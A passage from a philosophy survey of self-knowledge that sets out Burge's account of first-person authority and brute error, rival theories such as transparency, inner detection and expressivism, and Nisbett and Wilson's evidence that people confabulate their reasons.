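3. This is possible only if she has a warrant for her judgments about her attitudes that doesn't depend on observing herself as she would observe someone else.
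4. People do reason critically.
5. So they have such a warrant.

Burge defines critical reasoning as reasoning guided by "an appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such". A dog that stops digging when it smells the bone elsewhere is responding to a reason, but Anna also thinks of the taste *as* her reason and asks how well it supports her conclusion.

Sorgiovanni (2019), in *The Agential Point of View*, calls the requirement in the second step normative directness, and explains it by comparing a person's review of her own beliefs with her review of someone else's. Suppose Anna notices that her neighbour Bob buys bottled water. She reasonably infers that he thinks the tap water is unsafe and concludes that he ought to give up this belief. It doesn't follow that Bob has any reason to change his mind, since he may just like sparkling water. Her criticism applies to him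 only if she is also right about what he believes. Burge thinks there is no such gap when Anna reviews her own belief about the water. Reasonably finding the belief unsupported is itself a reason for her to drop it or look for better grounds. The requirement is direct in the sense that she needs no further premise to connect her criticism with the belief.

The third step extends the comparison. If Anna could learn what she believed only by watching herself buy bottled water, she might reasonably think she had a belief she didn't have, and her criticism would then miss its target, as it did with Bob. Burge allows that people sometimes learn about their beliefs this way, but he denies that critical reasoners could learn about all of them like this.

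Burge also argues that reflecting on their own thoughts makes people's reasoning more reasonable, which it couldn't do if they had no warrant for their judgments about those thoughts.

Burge holds that his argument also applies to someone who reasons critically only about other people, because such a person still relies on commitments of his own. If he criticizes Bob for thinking that old houses always have lead pipes, he is committed to some view about old houses. If he had no inclination to apply the same standards to that view, he wouldn't be a critical reasoner.

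Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, reconstructs Burge's argument in terms of obligation. Rational people are obliged to fit their beliefs to their evidence, which sometimes requires reviewing those beliefs. Nobody can be obliged to do what she can't do, so rational people must be able to know their beliefs. Gertler points out that this doesn't show how they know them. David Armstrong, who thought self-knowledge comes from the brain scanning itself, could accept that every rational creature must have a working scanner. Burge therefore needs the stronger claim that self-knowledge that depends on this kind of reliable causal link wouldn't be good enough for critical reasoning.

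### Brute error

A person can do everything right and still be mistaken. Burge calls such a mistake a brute error. Richardson (2026), in *Self-Understanding in the Face of Divine Thought Insertion*, gives the example of an expert in illusions who makes it look as if there is a dog in the room. A visitor who has good eyesight, takes normal care and has no reason for suspicion will believe there is a dog. His belief is false, but he has a warrant for it and nothing is wrong with him.

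Burge thinks that authoritative self-knowledge is not open to brute error, though he doesn't think it is free of all error. The overprotective mother's mistake in Alston's example differs from the visitor's. She sincerely says she only wants to keep her daughter from harm, although she is really afraid of a rival.

| | The visitor | The mother |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere statement | "There's a dog." | "I only want to keep her safe." |
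| Source of the mistake | A trick in the room | Her reluctance to admit a motive |
| What would have prevented it | Different surroundings | A more honest look at herself |
| Was the ability working properly? | Yes | No, on Burge's account |
| Did the person have the usual warrant? | Yes | No |

Burge defines brute error relative to a particular warrant. This helps with the case of Kate, who believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she resents her mother. Kate may have been reasonable to trust him, so her mistake may well be a brute error about her own mind. But she made it by relying on testimony, which gives her no special authority about herself. The reading notes *Burge, Tyler* (2012) list three ways Burge allows for someone to misjudge an attitude that people can usually judge without risk of brute error. The person may have a different sort of warrant, as Kate does, or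 may have reached the judgment by an unusual route, or some pathology may have interfered.

Burge's 1996 argument is meant to rule out the gap that a brute error would create. If Anna could be blamelessly wrong about what she believed, she could reasonably criticize a belief she didn't have.

In 2011 Burge added an argument about responsibility. People hold one another answerable for what they believe and do, and this has to stop at states that a person can be expected to get right. According to Richardson, Burge holds that someone who can understand a state only in a way that is liable to brute error is "not fully accountable for getting that state or event right". Suppose a juror votes to convict because she fails to notice that she has already made up her mind about the defendant. We blame her if she could have noticed through honest thought, but not if no amount of it would have helped.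 This is a good reason to believe that people's understanding of their own minds is not always liable to brute error. It leaves open which of their states they can know in this safer way, which Burge's 2011 account is meant to explain.

### How the 2011 account works

In *Self and Self-Understanding*, lectures he gave in 2007 and published in 2011, Burge explains how someone gets from having a belief to judging that she has it. Richardson illustrates the explanation with a person who believes that Mozart loved Haydn and asks herself what evidence she has for this. She judges "I believe that Mozart loved Haydn", and in this one act she reuses the content of her belief, represents the attitude as a belief, and attributes the whole to herself.

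Burge calls understanding a content by reusing it *betokening*. Richardson compares it to writing a note on the original page instead of on a photocopy. A photocopier can smudge a word, but someone who writes on the original can't have the wrong text in front of her. The idea extends Burge's old point that a judgment about a thought contains the thought.

The woman may not have thought about Mozart for months, however, so something has to make the belief available for her judgment. Burge says preservative memory does this by keeping a content together with the attitude a person took to it. According to Sorgiovanni, she doesn't need evidence that her memory is working before she relies on it, but she is entitled to rely on it because it is in fact working. She loses her entitlement to the judgment if her memory supplies the wrong content or attitude, or if she gets the content wrong through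 carelessness. In authoritative self-knowledge, then, having the warrant that normally supports a judgment guarantees that the judgment is right. She can still be wrong about her standing beliefs, but then she lacks that warrant.

The account also covers perceptions and sensations. The visitor fooled by the illusionist is wrong that there is a dog in the room, but he can judge correctly that he seems to see one. On Richardson's reading, the visual image becomes part of such a judgment, much as the content of a belief does. Burge says something similar about states such as pain. If the woman with the ice cube against her stomach is not in pain when she shouts that she is, Burge would have to say that fear interfered with her ability to tell what she was feeling. That seems plausible, since she was expecting a red-hot poker.

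Burge has more trouble explaining how people know their attitudes than how they know their contents, because the judgment "I believe that Mozart loved Haydn" contains the content of the belief but not the belief itself. He claims that memory keeps a record of the attitude and that a thinker with normal understanding will identify it correctly. This might well be true, but it depends on how healthy minds work and doesn't follow from the structure of the judgment. So Burge now explains how people know their attitudes, which he didn't do in 1988, but this explanation is less secure than the one he gives for content.

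According to the notes in *Burge, Tyler*, Burge also argues that people can be immune to brute error when they judge that one thing is a reason for another. If so, Anna may be especially secure in judging whether one of her thoughts supports another. But she could be right about this and still be wrong about whether the taste of the water led her to believe it was unsafe.

Some people with schizophrenia report that thoughts in their minds belong to someone else, which might seem to show that people can be wrong about whose thoughts they are having. Burge replies that these patients' capacities are malfunctioning, so their cases are not exceptions to his view. Richardson offers a counterexample with a healthy person. Suppose God puts a thought into her mind and hides this from her. She will take the thought to be her own, and Richardson argues that she will be mistaken even though all her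 faculties are working properly.

This depends on what it means to call a thought one's own. Richardson thinks a person who says "I think that p" normally claims to be producing the thought, not just to have it. But people often pick up opinions from conversations they have forgotten, and they aren't wrong to say they hold those opinions. If the woman in Richardson's example has the thought, then "I am thinking this" is true, and her mistake is about where the thought came from.

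### Can people revise beliefs without thinking about them?

Most changes of mind involve no review of one's own beliefs. Bob sees rain through the window and stops believing that the day will be dry, without first judging that he has this belief. Sorgiovanni accepts that a person's beliefs about the world can give her reasons to believe other things without relying on beliefs about her own mind. If she believes that it is Sunday and that the shop is shut on Sundays, she already has a reason to believe that the shop is shut.

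Burge can agree with all this, because he doesn't claim that every kind of reasoning requires self-knowledge. The child and the dog reason without it. His argument concerns people who also examine their reasons, so the objection succeeds only if they don't really do this or if doing it makes no difference.

Byrd, in *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, suspects that reflecting on one's own reasoning makes less difference than Burge thinks. People often feel in control of their reasoning when they are reasoning badly, for instance about politics, and psychologists have found that reflection improves thinking in some areas but not in general. Byrd also doubts that anyone's relation to their own attitudes could be immediate, as Burge claims it is in critical reasoning, because every event in a brain is influenced by others.

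The point about the brain doesn't affect Burge's argument, which concerns what a person has reason to do, not how many neural steps she takes to do it. The evidence about bad reflection is more of a problem for him, but his argument requires only that reflection sometimes improve reasoning, as Anna's does. Even a critic reasons critically when he reviews his own objections and drops the weaker ones.

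Gertler's objection is harder to answer. She describes two jurors who both believe that the defendant is guilty and both realize that their evidence is weak. One stops believing it at once. The other finds that he still thinks of the defendant as guilty, so he repeatedly imagines the man asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. Burge would say only the first juror is reasoning critically. Gertler accepts this but denies that it has anything to do with how the jurors know what they believe. Both might have learned it by introspective observation, for example by picturing the defendant and noticing that he seemed guilty. They differ only in whether realizing that the evidence is weak is enough to end the belief.

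She compares the second juror to a marine learning to use a robotic arm. Before his injury, the marine saluted an officer by simply raising his arm. Now he has to think about flexing a muscle he no longer has. Once he has mastered the new arm, he can again do directly what he has reason to do. Nobody would explain this improvement by saying he had acquired a special entitlement to know where his arm was.

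Sorgiovanni replies that Gertler has described the wrong kind of directness. The first juror's realization directly causes her to drop the belief, but Burge claims that it gives her a reason to drop it, whether or not she does. If she knew about her belief only by observation, she could reasonably be wrong about having it, and her criticism would then give her no reason to change what she actually thought.

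Sorgiovanni is right that these are different relations, but it isn't obvious that critical reasoning always needs the one Burge describes. Sorgiovanni considers a man who infers from his own behaviour that he believes a friend has wronged him. He can think of nothing the friend has done to wrong him, so he concludes that the belief is unreasonable. This looks like critical reasoning, although the man could be blamelessly wrong about what he believes. Sorgiovanni responds by treating direct bearing as part of a norm for reviewing one's own beliefs, not as a condition for critical reasoning to take place. He thinks the norm applies only when the reviewer and the belief belong to a single point of view, and that they don't if the reviewer could be reasonable but wrong about having the belief.

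An opponent can reply that a reasoner's beliefs and her review of them belong to a single point of view because they belong to one person, who will have to act on whatever she ends up believing. Burge's 1996 argument makes it very plausible that critical reasoners must usually be right about the beliefs they review, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they can never be blamelessly wrong.

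### Does needing self-knowledge give us a right to it?

Christopher Peacocke raised a problem for Burge that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma. Either people are entitled to judgments about their attitudes because critical reasoning depends on those judgments, or critical reasoning can depend on those judgments because people are already entitled to them. Burge chooses the first option, but critical reasoning's need for these judgments may not entitle people to them, just as a court's need for a witness doesn't make her reliable. The second option seems more natural, but it leaves the entitlement unexplained.

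Larkin's *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* separates two arguments that readers might find in Burge. The first starts from the premise that critical reasoning is reasonable and infers that the judgments it depends on must have a warrant. Because this argument starts from something people evidently do, it doesn't simply assume that they have the warrant they need. But it leaves open where the warrant comes from, and the source might just be a reliable mechanism like Armstrong's scanner. The second argument is that people have a warrant for these judgments *because* critical reasoning requires them. Larkin thinks Burge intended this second argument, and that it gives people far too much warrant.

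1. If Burge is right about brute error, her judgment must be true to play its part in the reasoning.
2. It is true only if she does believe that there is a table in front of her.
3. So the reasoning requires her to have this belief about the table.
4. People have a warrant for whatever critical reasoning requires them to believe.
5. So she has a warrant for her belief about the table, however she came by it.

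The conclusion is absurd, but Burge can reject the fourth step. Anna's review of her belief about the water also required her to have that belief, and she found that it had almost no support. If a belief gained a warrant just by being reviewed, no belief could fail a review. The principle is more plausible if it covers only the judgments a person relies on in *carrying out* the review. Those include Anna's judgment that she believes the water is unsafe, but not her belief that it is unsafe.

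This narrower principle still faces Peacocke's dilemma. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge's later account, from 2011, explains why the role of self-knowledge in critical reasoning is only part of the source of the entitlement. The rest comes from the abilities that preserve a content and make it available for reuse. This answer is better because it helps explain why Anna's judgments are trustworthy, as well as why she needs them.

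### What can a listener tell?

On Burge's account, self-judgments with the usual warrant are always true, but this is of little use to a listener who can't tell which ones have it. Suppose two mothers say "I only want to keep her safe" with equal sincerity. One is right about herself, while the other is hiding her fear of a rival from herself. For Burge, only the first has the warrant, but the listener can't tell them apart by what they say, and the second mother can't warn him because she doesn't know that anything is wrong.

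A listener can use Burge's account to work out what might make a report unreliable, although Burge was explaining what speakers know, not advising listeners. A listener deciding whether to believe the visitor who reports a dog may have to ask about the lighting, the distance and whether there is an illusionist in the house. With either mother, he can ignore the surroundings and ask only whether she is upset or tired, whether she has a motive for seeing herself in a certain light, and whether what she does fits what she says. If he finds no such problem, he can take her word, as people ordinarily do.

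The advice is useful only if he can recognize malfunction and misuse independently of the false reports they produce. He can in the mother's case, because her motive shows in how she treats young women who visit the house. Other cases are less clear. Suppose a father sincerely says he believes his two daughters are equally clever, yet he always takes difficult questions to the elder. He isn't ill, and he may have thought carefully about the matter. A defender of Burge could say that the father does believe what he says but has a habit that doesn't fit the belief, or that he has misjudged his belief through some subtle failure of attention. But if the only evidence of that failure is his false report, calling it a malfunction explains nothing, and his younger daughter still doesn't know whether to believe him.

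## Other explanations of first-person authority

On Burge's account, the younger daughter would have to ask whether her father's abilities are working properly before deciding how far to believe him. Other philosophers think first-person authority has a different source, so a listener who followed them would ask different questions.

Suppose Ruth says, "I believe the bridge is safe." In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian allows only three ways she could know that she believes this. She could infer it from other things she knows, observe it by looking inward, or know it on the basis of nothing, or at least nothing empirical. He finds fault with all three, although he is confident that one of them will work in the end.

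### Inferring one's own beliefs

Leo has to infer what Ruth believes from what she says and does. Ryle thought that Ruth learns her own beliefs in the same way, but with more evidence. Boghossian's counterexample is a thought that has only just occurred to someone, such as that bad composers sometimes write great arias. The thinker knows at once what she thought, but the thought has not yet affected anything she does, so she cannot have inferred it from her behaviour.

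He has a more general argument for internalists about justification, who hold that a belief is justified only if it is reasonable from the believer's own point of view. A standard example is a man who is clairvoyant but has no good reason to think so. He suddenly believes the President is in New York, although the news reports and television pictures all place the President in Washington. His belief is true and has a reliable source, but it is irrational. Internalists conclude that someone who bases one belief on another is justified only if she knows she has the other belief and sees how it supports her conclusion. This requirement is a problem if Ruth can know her beliefs only by inference.

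1. Ruth infers that she believes the bridge is safe from another belief, for example that she often crosses it.
2. She must know that she has this other belief.
3. She can know this only by inferring it from a further belief, which she must also know that she has.
4. This continues without end, so she never knows any of her beliefs.

If internalism is right, people must know some of their beliefs without inference. But the regress argument doesn't show that inference is rare, and Peter Carruthers thinks people learn about their attitudes by interpreting themselves.

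### Asking about the bridge instead

Ruth could also make an inference that doesn't involve her behaviour. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that if someone asks a man whether he believes there will be a third world war, he thinks about world affairs rather than himself, his eyes "directed outward—upon the world". If he concludes that there will be a war, he says that he believes it. Philosophers call this method *transparency*, because the man looks through a question about his mind to one about the world. Similarly, Ruth asks herself whether the bridge is safe, remembers that engineers inspected it last spring, and gives Leo her answer.

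It is odd that this should work, since Leo asked about Ruth and the inspection is evidence about a bridge. In the exchange between Byrne and Boyle, Byrne treats the method as an inference from a single premise:

The bridge is safe; therefore, I believe that the bridge is safe.

Borgoni (2016), in *Basic self-knowledge and transparency*, explains why Byrne thinks this inference gives Ruth knowledge, although it looks like terrible reasoning because plenty of bridges are safe without her believing anything about them. Nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. So whenever Ruth infers from the bridge's safety that she believes it is safe, her conclusion is true, even if the bridge is unsafe. Her access to her belief is therefore privileged. It is also peculiar, because she would often be wrong if she inferred from the bridge's safety that *Leo* believed it was safe.

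Byrne's defence won't satisfy an internalist, who would require Ruth to know that she believes the bridge is safe before she could infer anything from its being safe. But whether she believes it is what she is trying to find out. Byrne relies instead on the fact that the inference could hardly give her a false conclusion, whether or not she can see why.

Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that the method may create a belief instead of revealing one. Ruth may have distrusted the bridge for years. When Leo asks, she remembers the inspection and decides on the spot that the bridge is safe. Her report is true of her new judgment but a poor guide to what she believed when he asked. A defender can reply that most questions don't change anyone's mind. Someone who asks herself whether Paris is the capital of France normally retrieves an old belief. This is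 a fair answer for settled matters, but the safety of the bridge may not be settled for Ruth, and she might not notice whether she is recalling a belief or forming one.

Baker observes in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* that transparency also works better for belief than for other attitudes. Ruth can decide that a rest would be desirable without intending to take one, so she can't learn what she intends by thinking about the merits of a rest.

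Borgoni tests whether transparency could at least explain Burge's basic self-knowledge, as in "I hereby judge that the bridge is safe", where the thought and the self-ascription are a single act. It isn't enough for the two to occur at the same time. Borgoni imagines Paul, who sees his dismayed face in a mirror and concludes that he is thinking about his pitiful life again. He is right, and he is still having the thought when he draws the conclusion, but the conclusion is a separate judgment about it.

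Borgoni argues that transparency can't produce Burge's judgments, whether or not it is an inference. If it is, Ruth judges that the bridge is safe and then ascribes that judgment to herself, which takes two acts. If it isn't, she thinks only about the bridge. This last claim seems too strong, since Ruth is also thinking about herself by the time she says "I believe". But Borgoni is right that nothing in the method combines the two thoughts in a single act. A defender of transparency can admit this and use Burge's account for those judgments. Borgoni objects that transparency theorists haven't limited their claims in this way and that a theory of self-knowledge ought to cover its clearest examples. This counts against transparency as a complete theory, but transparency may still explain how Ruth knows that she believes the bridge is safe, which Burge's 1988 account doesn't.

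### Inner detection

Armstrong's idea that the brain scans itself is a version of inner observation. On his view, Ruth's belief causes her, through a reliable mechanism, to believe that she has it. Boghossian counts this as observation because the mechanism does for her thoughts what the senses do for the things around her. He used the coins to argue that nobody can tell what a thought is about by inspecting it. But a scanner might not have to inspect the thought if it copied the content of Ruth's belief and put "I believe that" in front. She would then have the right content although no part of her had examined it. The mechanism would still have to register that the state was a belief and not a hope.

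*In My 'Mind's Eye'* (Macdonald 2014) keeps the reliable causal link without the scanner. Macdonald describes driving home after a long day and realizing, at a familiar junction, that she has been going over an interview for promotion instead of watching the road. The rumination came first and then caught her attention. In another example, Sam asks Joe which opera he wants to see. Nothing comes to mind at first, but then Joe recalls that he has wanted to see *Aida*. His recollection is his reason for judging that he remembers this. Macdonald concludes that the recollection and the judgment are separate states, because a reason differs from what it is a reason for.

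Her account covers the ordinary case in which someone notices a thought already under way, which Burge's self-verifying judgments do not cover. She limits it to the contents of current conscious thoughts. It would explain how Ruth knows she is thinking that the bridge is safe, but not how she knows that she believes it. Reports of current thoughts fail when the causal link fails. Macdonald thinks that a perfectly rational person might misidentify what she was wondering about, which would be a brute error of the kind Burge rules out.

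Davidson complains that such explanations only raise the question of why people should see their own minds any better than other people's. But the mechanism connects Ruth's judgments with her own thoughts and not with Leo's, much as her nerves let her feel hunger in her own stomach and not in his. This explains why her access is peculiar. Whether it is also privileged depends on how well the mechanism works, and people took one another's word about their thoughts long before anyone could have checked how well it works.

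### Making up one's mind

The remaining accounts try to explain first-person authority without appealing to evidence. Boghossian doubted that they could, partly because attention improves self-knowledge. Richard Moran explains the role of attention differently. When Ruth considers whether the bridge is safe, she attends to the reasons for thinking so and makes up her mind by weighing them. Moran agrees with Evans that she answers Leo by thinking about the bridge, but he doesn't think she infers her belief from what she finds. According to Gwynne (2020), Moran and Boyle hold that thinking about a subject can justify people in ascribing beliefs to themselves because their beliefs are products of their capacity to make up their minds.

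This explanation fits considered opinions and decisions best, and fits a fear of heights badly, since deliberation may not change the fear at all. Ruth's report fails if what she thinks doesn't match her conclusion, as happened with Gertler's juror, who decided that the evidence was weak but went on thinking of the defendant as guilty.

Boyle develops the view in his 2024 book *Transparency and Reflection*, which Roessler discusses in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*. Roessler imagines asking an expert on international affairs how she knows that she believes there will be a war. She replies that she has just judged that there will be one, which is good evidence that she believes it because her judgments usually express her beliefs. Boyle responds to such an answer that he "should demand to speak to the believer herself", not to her biographer. The expert has treated her belief as a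 fact to discover, so her words no longer express it.

On Boyle's own account, to believe something is to have an answer to a question, and a person who answers a question is implicitly aware of doing so. Roessler illustrates implicit awareness with a variation on an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A man counting cigarettes may attend only to the cigarettes, but if someone asks what he is doing, he can say at once that he is counting them. Similarly, Boyle thinks Ruth is already implicitly aware of her belief and only has to reflect to make this awareness explicit. He adds that implicit awareness doesn't require the concept of belief.

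Roessler thinks this addition leads to a dilemma. If implicit awareness is already knowledge *that* one believes something, it seems to require the concept of belief. If it isn't, it looks like Ruth's basis for acquiring that knowledge, and Boyle has brought back the kind of explanation he wanted to replace. Roessler suggests dropping the addition, so that Ruth's implicit awareness is just her ability to say what she believes without having to find out. Anyone who can judge that a bridge is safe must be able to deal with questions such as "How do you know?", and this requires some grasp of what they believe and why.

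This reply is modest, and it doesn't provide the justification Boyle was looking for. But Roessler also explains why Ruth thinks about the bridge when the question seems to be about her. Leo is treating her as a witness and wants an opinion he can use, not a psychiatric assessment of her.

### Could someone be blind to her own beliefs?

According to *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott, 2017), Boyle has also held that believing something and believing that one believes it are a single state. This is a *constitutive* theory. Other constitutive theorists hold that believing something partly consists in believing that one does, or that believing that one has a belief partly consists in having it. On any of these views, Ruth needs no detector to connect her belief with her knowledge of it, because the two are not separate.

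Sydney Shoemaker's main argument for such a theory concerns a man called George, who is *self-blind*. George is as rational as anyone else and has the concept of belief, but he can learn what he believes only by watching what he does, as other people could. Shoemaker argues that nobody could be like this.

1. George's evidence might show that it is raining while his behaviour suggested that he didn't believe it. He would then have grounds for saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", the kind of statement in Moore's paradox. Being rational, he would see that he shouldn't say this.
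2. He understands what belief is, so when someone asks whether he believes something, he will say yes whenever he would say that it is true.
3. He will also say "I believe" when he wants to be cautious, as in "I believe my keys are in the office."
4. So he will talk about his beliefs exactly as everyone else does, and nothing will show that he is self-blind.
5. If self-blindness were possible, something would show it. So it isn't possible.

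Shoemaker concludes that a person's belief and her awareness of it can't be independent, as they would be if she became aware of the belief by detecting it.

Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but rejects this conclusion. Two properties can be independent even if some things can't have one without the other. For example, weighing a tonne is independent of being an animal, since boulders can weigh a tonne, but an elephant can't weigh a tonne without being an animal. Likewise, self-blindness may be impossible because of the nature of rational people, not the nature of belief.

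Parrott explains why with an example. He notices that he often checks his locks and looks over his shoulder in the street, and he concludes that he believes the neighbourhood is unsafe. His habits are good evidence of the belief but no evidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe. Anyone who learned about all her beliefs this way would have to accept that each of them might have no reasons behind it. A rational person can't take that attitude to all her beliefs, because she expects them to change when she finds that the reasons for them are bad.

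People are also sometimes ignorant of their beliefs or wrong about them. A professor may be convinced that degrees from his own university are superior and fail to realize it even when he thinks carefully. If a belief and one's knowledge of it are separate, tiredness or distraction can explain such failures. Some constitutive theorists instead limit their theory to a special class of beliefs that they call commitments. Shoemaker requires background conditions such as rationality. He and Akeel Bilgrami also think that a self-deceived person is right about the belief she reports but has another that conflicts with it. These replies are consistent, but Parrott's explanation is simpler and preserves the special position of the first person.

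### Knowing what one thinks but not that one thinks it

Fred Dretske holds that people have a privileged way of knowing *what* they think but not of knowing *that* they think it. On his view, when Ruth consciously thinks that the bridge is safe, she has a privileged way of knowing what she thinks about the bridge, but not of knowing that she is thinking it. Roche and Roche, in *Authority without privilege*, trace this to his view that knowing something always means knowing it rather than certain alternatives.

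- She has a privileged way of knowing that she thinks the bridge is safe rather than that it is narrow or that it is old.
- She has no privileged way of knowing that she thinks the bridge is safe rather than hoping or fearing that it is.

Dretske compares this with a magazine, the *Philosophical Gazette*, that has promised to publish whatever he writes. He can find out what it will publish by looking at what he has written, but he needs the editors' promise to know that they will publish it. Similarly, Ruth is aware of what she thinks, a proposition about a bridge, but nothing about that proposition shows that she thinks it. Likewise, Dretske can easily tell his cousins apart, though nothing in their looks shows that they are his cousins.

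Roche and Roche object that if a proposition reveals nothing, Ruth can't even learn from it what she is thinking. Leo may have the same proposition in mind and know that Ruth is thinking something, but he can't conclude that she is thinking *this*. Ruth could conclude it if she were aware of herself thinking it, but Dretske denies that people observe their own thoughts. The objection seems right, and Burge's account of basic self-knowledge already better explains the part Dretske wanted to keep, which is that people know what they are thinking.

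Roche and Roche suggest that Dretske's followers should separate authority from privileged knowledge altogether. Dretske describes a small child, Sarah, who has no concept of thought and so knows nothing about her thoughts. Someone who wants to know whether Sarah thinks her father is home should still ask her whether he is home, because her answer will express what she thinks. A driver consults the fuel gauge for much the same reason, although the gauge has no knowledge of how much fuel is in the tank.

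They also show that Ruth can be the right person to ask even if she isn't very reliable. Suppose Leo could ask either Ruth or her brother Max whether the bridge is safe. Let A be that Ruth thinks it is safe, and B that she says yes. Let C be that Max thinks it is safe, and D that he says yes. Assume that each of them is equally likely to think what they say, and that Max's answer bears on Ruth's opinion only through what it shows about his own. Then

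Pr(A | D) = Pr(C | D) × Pr(A | C) + Pr(not C | D) × Pr(A | not C).

Suppose Pr(A | B) and Pr(C | D) are both 0.9, and the chance that Ruth thinks the bridge is safe is 0.7 if Max does and 0.4 if he doesn't. Then the probability that Ruth thinks the bridge is safe is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67 given Max's yes, and 0.9 given her own. Even when the answers are less reliable, hers remains the better guide to her opinion as long as Leo can learn more about that opinion from her answer than from knowing Max's opinion.

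### Showing a belief by stating it

Sarah's answer is about her father and doesn't mention her mind. Dorit Bar-On's *neo-expressivism* extends the idea to statements such as "I believe the bridge is safe." *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (Winokur, 2021) defends this view, explaining that people have authority when they ascribe mental states to themselves because doing so displays those states, whether or not they also know about them. A groan and the sentence "I'm in pain" can both display pain, but only the sentence is also a statement that can be true or false.

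The account works best for spontaneous remarks. At the end of a long walk, Winokur's narrator says that he is tired and hungry and wants to go home, and his friend agrees. It would be odd to treat his remark as the result of an inquiry. Insincerity and verbal mistakes can undermine any self-report, and self-deception can also deprive a remark like this of its authority.

But if Ruth's words display her belief, it is hard to see how she could be sincere and wrong, since she can't display a belief she doesn't have. A neo-expressivist can answer that an act that normally displays a state may sometimes fail to display it. The woman who expected a red-hot poker and felt an ice cube cried out as people in pain do. If she wasn't in pain, her cry was sincere but displayed only her terror. This answer is reasonable, but Leo still needs some way to tell successful displays from failed ones. Winokur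 doesn't deny that people usually also know their own minds. He thinks this knowledge matters for other reasons, for instance because it lets them argue and work together.

### Authority as a default

Crispin Wright explains first-person authority by how we treat what people say about their minds, not by a source inside the speaker. Parrott calls this account deflationary. Wright takes it as a basic principle, with no further explanation, that in suitable conditions a person believes that a bridge is safe if and only if she believes that she believes it. Leo may take Ruth's word because taking people's word is part of how we talk about beliefs at all. He should set her report aside only when he has a reason to doubt it. The account covers a very wide range of reports, since it doesn't depend on any particular mechanism.

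Davidson objects that a similar proposal merely restates what we wanted to explain. If we give self-reports special respect only by convention, we can still ask why the convention covers beliefs and not, say, the state of one's liver. Richard Rorty offered a story that could answer this. At first, people ascribed mental states to themselves and to others by watching behaviour. Then they noticed that they could do it in their own case without watching, and that these reports explained what people did better than outsiders' guesses. So they made it a rule to respect them. Davidson replies that a sceptic could still doubt whether ascriptions made with and without watching behaviour are about the same states. Even so, Rorty's story gives a reason for the practice. It also makes the default of trusting self-reports depend on how well they explain behaviour, so Wright would be wrong that nothing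 further explains that default.

### Knowing what one's own words mean

Davidson looks for the difference between Ruth and Leo in the words they use. He begins by assuming they both know that Ruth holds the sentence "The bridge is safe" to be true and knows what she means by it. It follows that Ruth knows what she believes, but Leo may not, because he could be wrong about what her words mean.

Davidson then has to show why people may presume that speakers know what they mean. He imagines two people who share no language and have to learn to communicate. All the speaker can do is use her sounds consistently for things she thinks the hearer can see. The hearer can rely only on the pattern in how she uses them. If she regularly makes a certain sound when a bridge is in view, that sound means a bridge. Her regular use of her words gives them their meaning, so it makes no sense to suppose that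 she applies them to the wrong things most of the time. Ruth can still misuse a particular word. For example, she may think that "safe" applies to any bridge that nobody has fallen off.

This fits externalism well, since Ruth does not need to know the nature of the things that give her words their meaning. Davidson therefore rejects the picture of thoughts as objects in front of the mind. Nobody knows everything about an object, so if thoughts were such objects, a person could always mistake one for another.

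Davidson says much less about attitudes, because he assumes at the start that Ruth holds the sentence true and that everyone knows it. He does this to avoid building an advantage for Ruth into his explanation. But Leo may understand her words perfectly and still wonder whether she accepts them. Davidson could rightly reply that hearers can usually tell this from how people speak and act, but Ruth's authority about whether she holds the sentence true would still need an explanation.

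### The long way round

A week later, Leo discovers that Ruth walks an extra mile to cross by the road bridge when she is alone. She has no reason to lie to him, and she still says she believes the footbridge is safe.

| Account | What Ruth's report gives Leo | What the detour suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Inner detection | A reading of her state of mind | The mechanism may have gone wrong |
| Transparency | Her judgment when she considers the bridge | She may believe something else when she isn't considering it |
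| Commitment | The view she is prepared to defend | She is failing to live up to it |
| Constitutive theory | A belief she has, if conditions are normal | She also has a belief that conflicts with it |
| Expression | A display of her belief | Her words may have displayed something else, such as a wish |
| Default | A report he may accept without evidence | He now has a reason to question it |
| Davidson | A sentence whose meaning she knows | She may not really hold the sentence true |

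The accounts disagree most sharply over whether Ruth is mistaken about herself. Moran can accept her report and criticize her conduct instead. Parrott would probably say that she still believes the bridge is unsafe. In a later stage of his example, the neighbourhood has become safe and he would say so if asked, but he still glances over his shoulder, and he thinks he may still hold the old belief. If beliefs are dispositions that show over time, as Davidson holds, the detour counts against her report, though a single habit isn't enough to overturn it.

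Leo can get most of what he needs without settling this. He should ask about the inspection to find out whether the bridge will hold him, and give more weight to the detour when judging whether she will take his daughter across it. If he asks why she goes by the road, she may tell him that she likes the exercise. She might be right, but neither thinking about the benefits of exercise nor knowing what she means by "exercise" can tell her whether those benefits are why she goes that way.

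## Psychological evidence that people misreport their reasons

When Ruth says that she goes by the road bridge for the exercise, she is explaining her own behaviour. Psychologists test explanations like this by changing one detail of a situation. If people then choose differently, the experimenter knows something about why they chose as they did and can compare it with the reasons they give.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many such comparisons and added new experiments. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, although people are aware of the results, such as a preference or the solution to a problem. When asked how they reached a result, people say what would plausibly have led to it, and this may feel to them like looking inward.

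### Stockings and detergents

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it. In a survey using four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to prefer whichever was on the right. The experimenters discovered the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

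Philosophers often add a detail when they retell the stocking study. For example, *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* says that participants explained their choice by the stockings' "knit, sheerness, and weave". The 1977 article gives these only as examples of reasons that would seem plausible, and it doesn't record what individual shoppers said.

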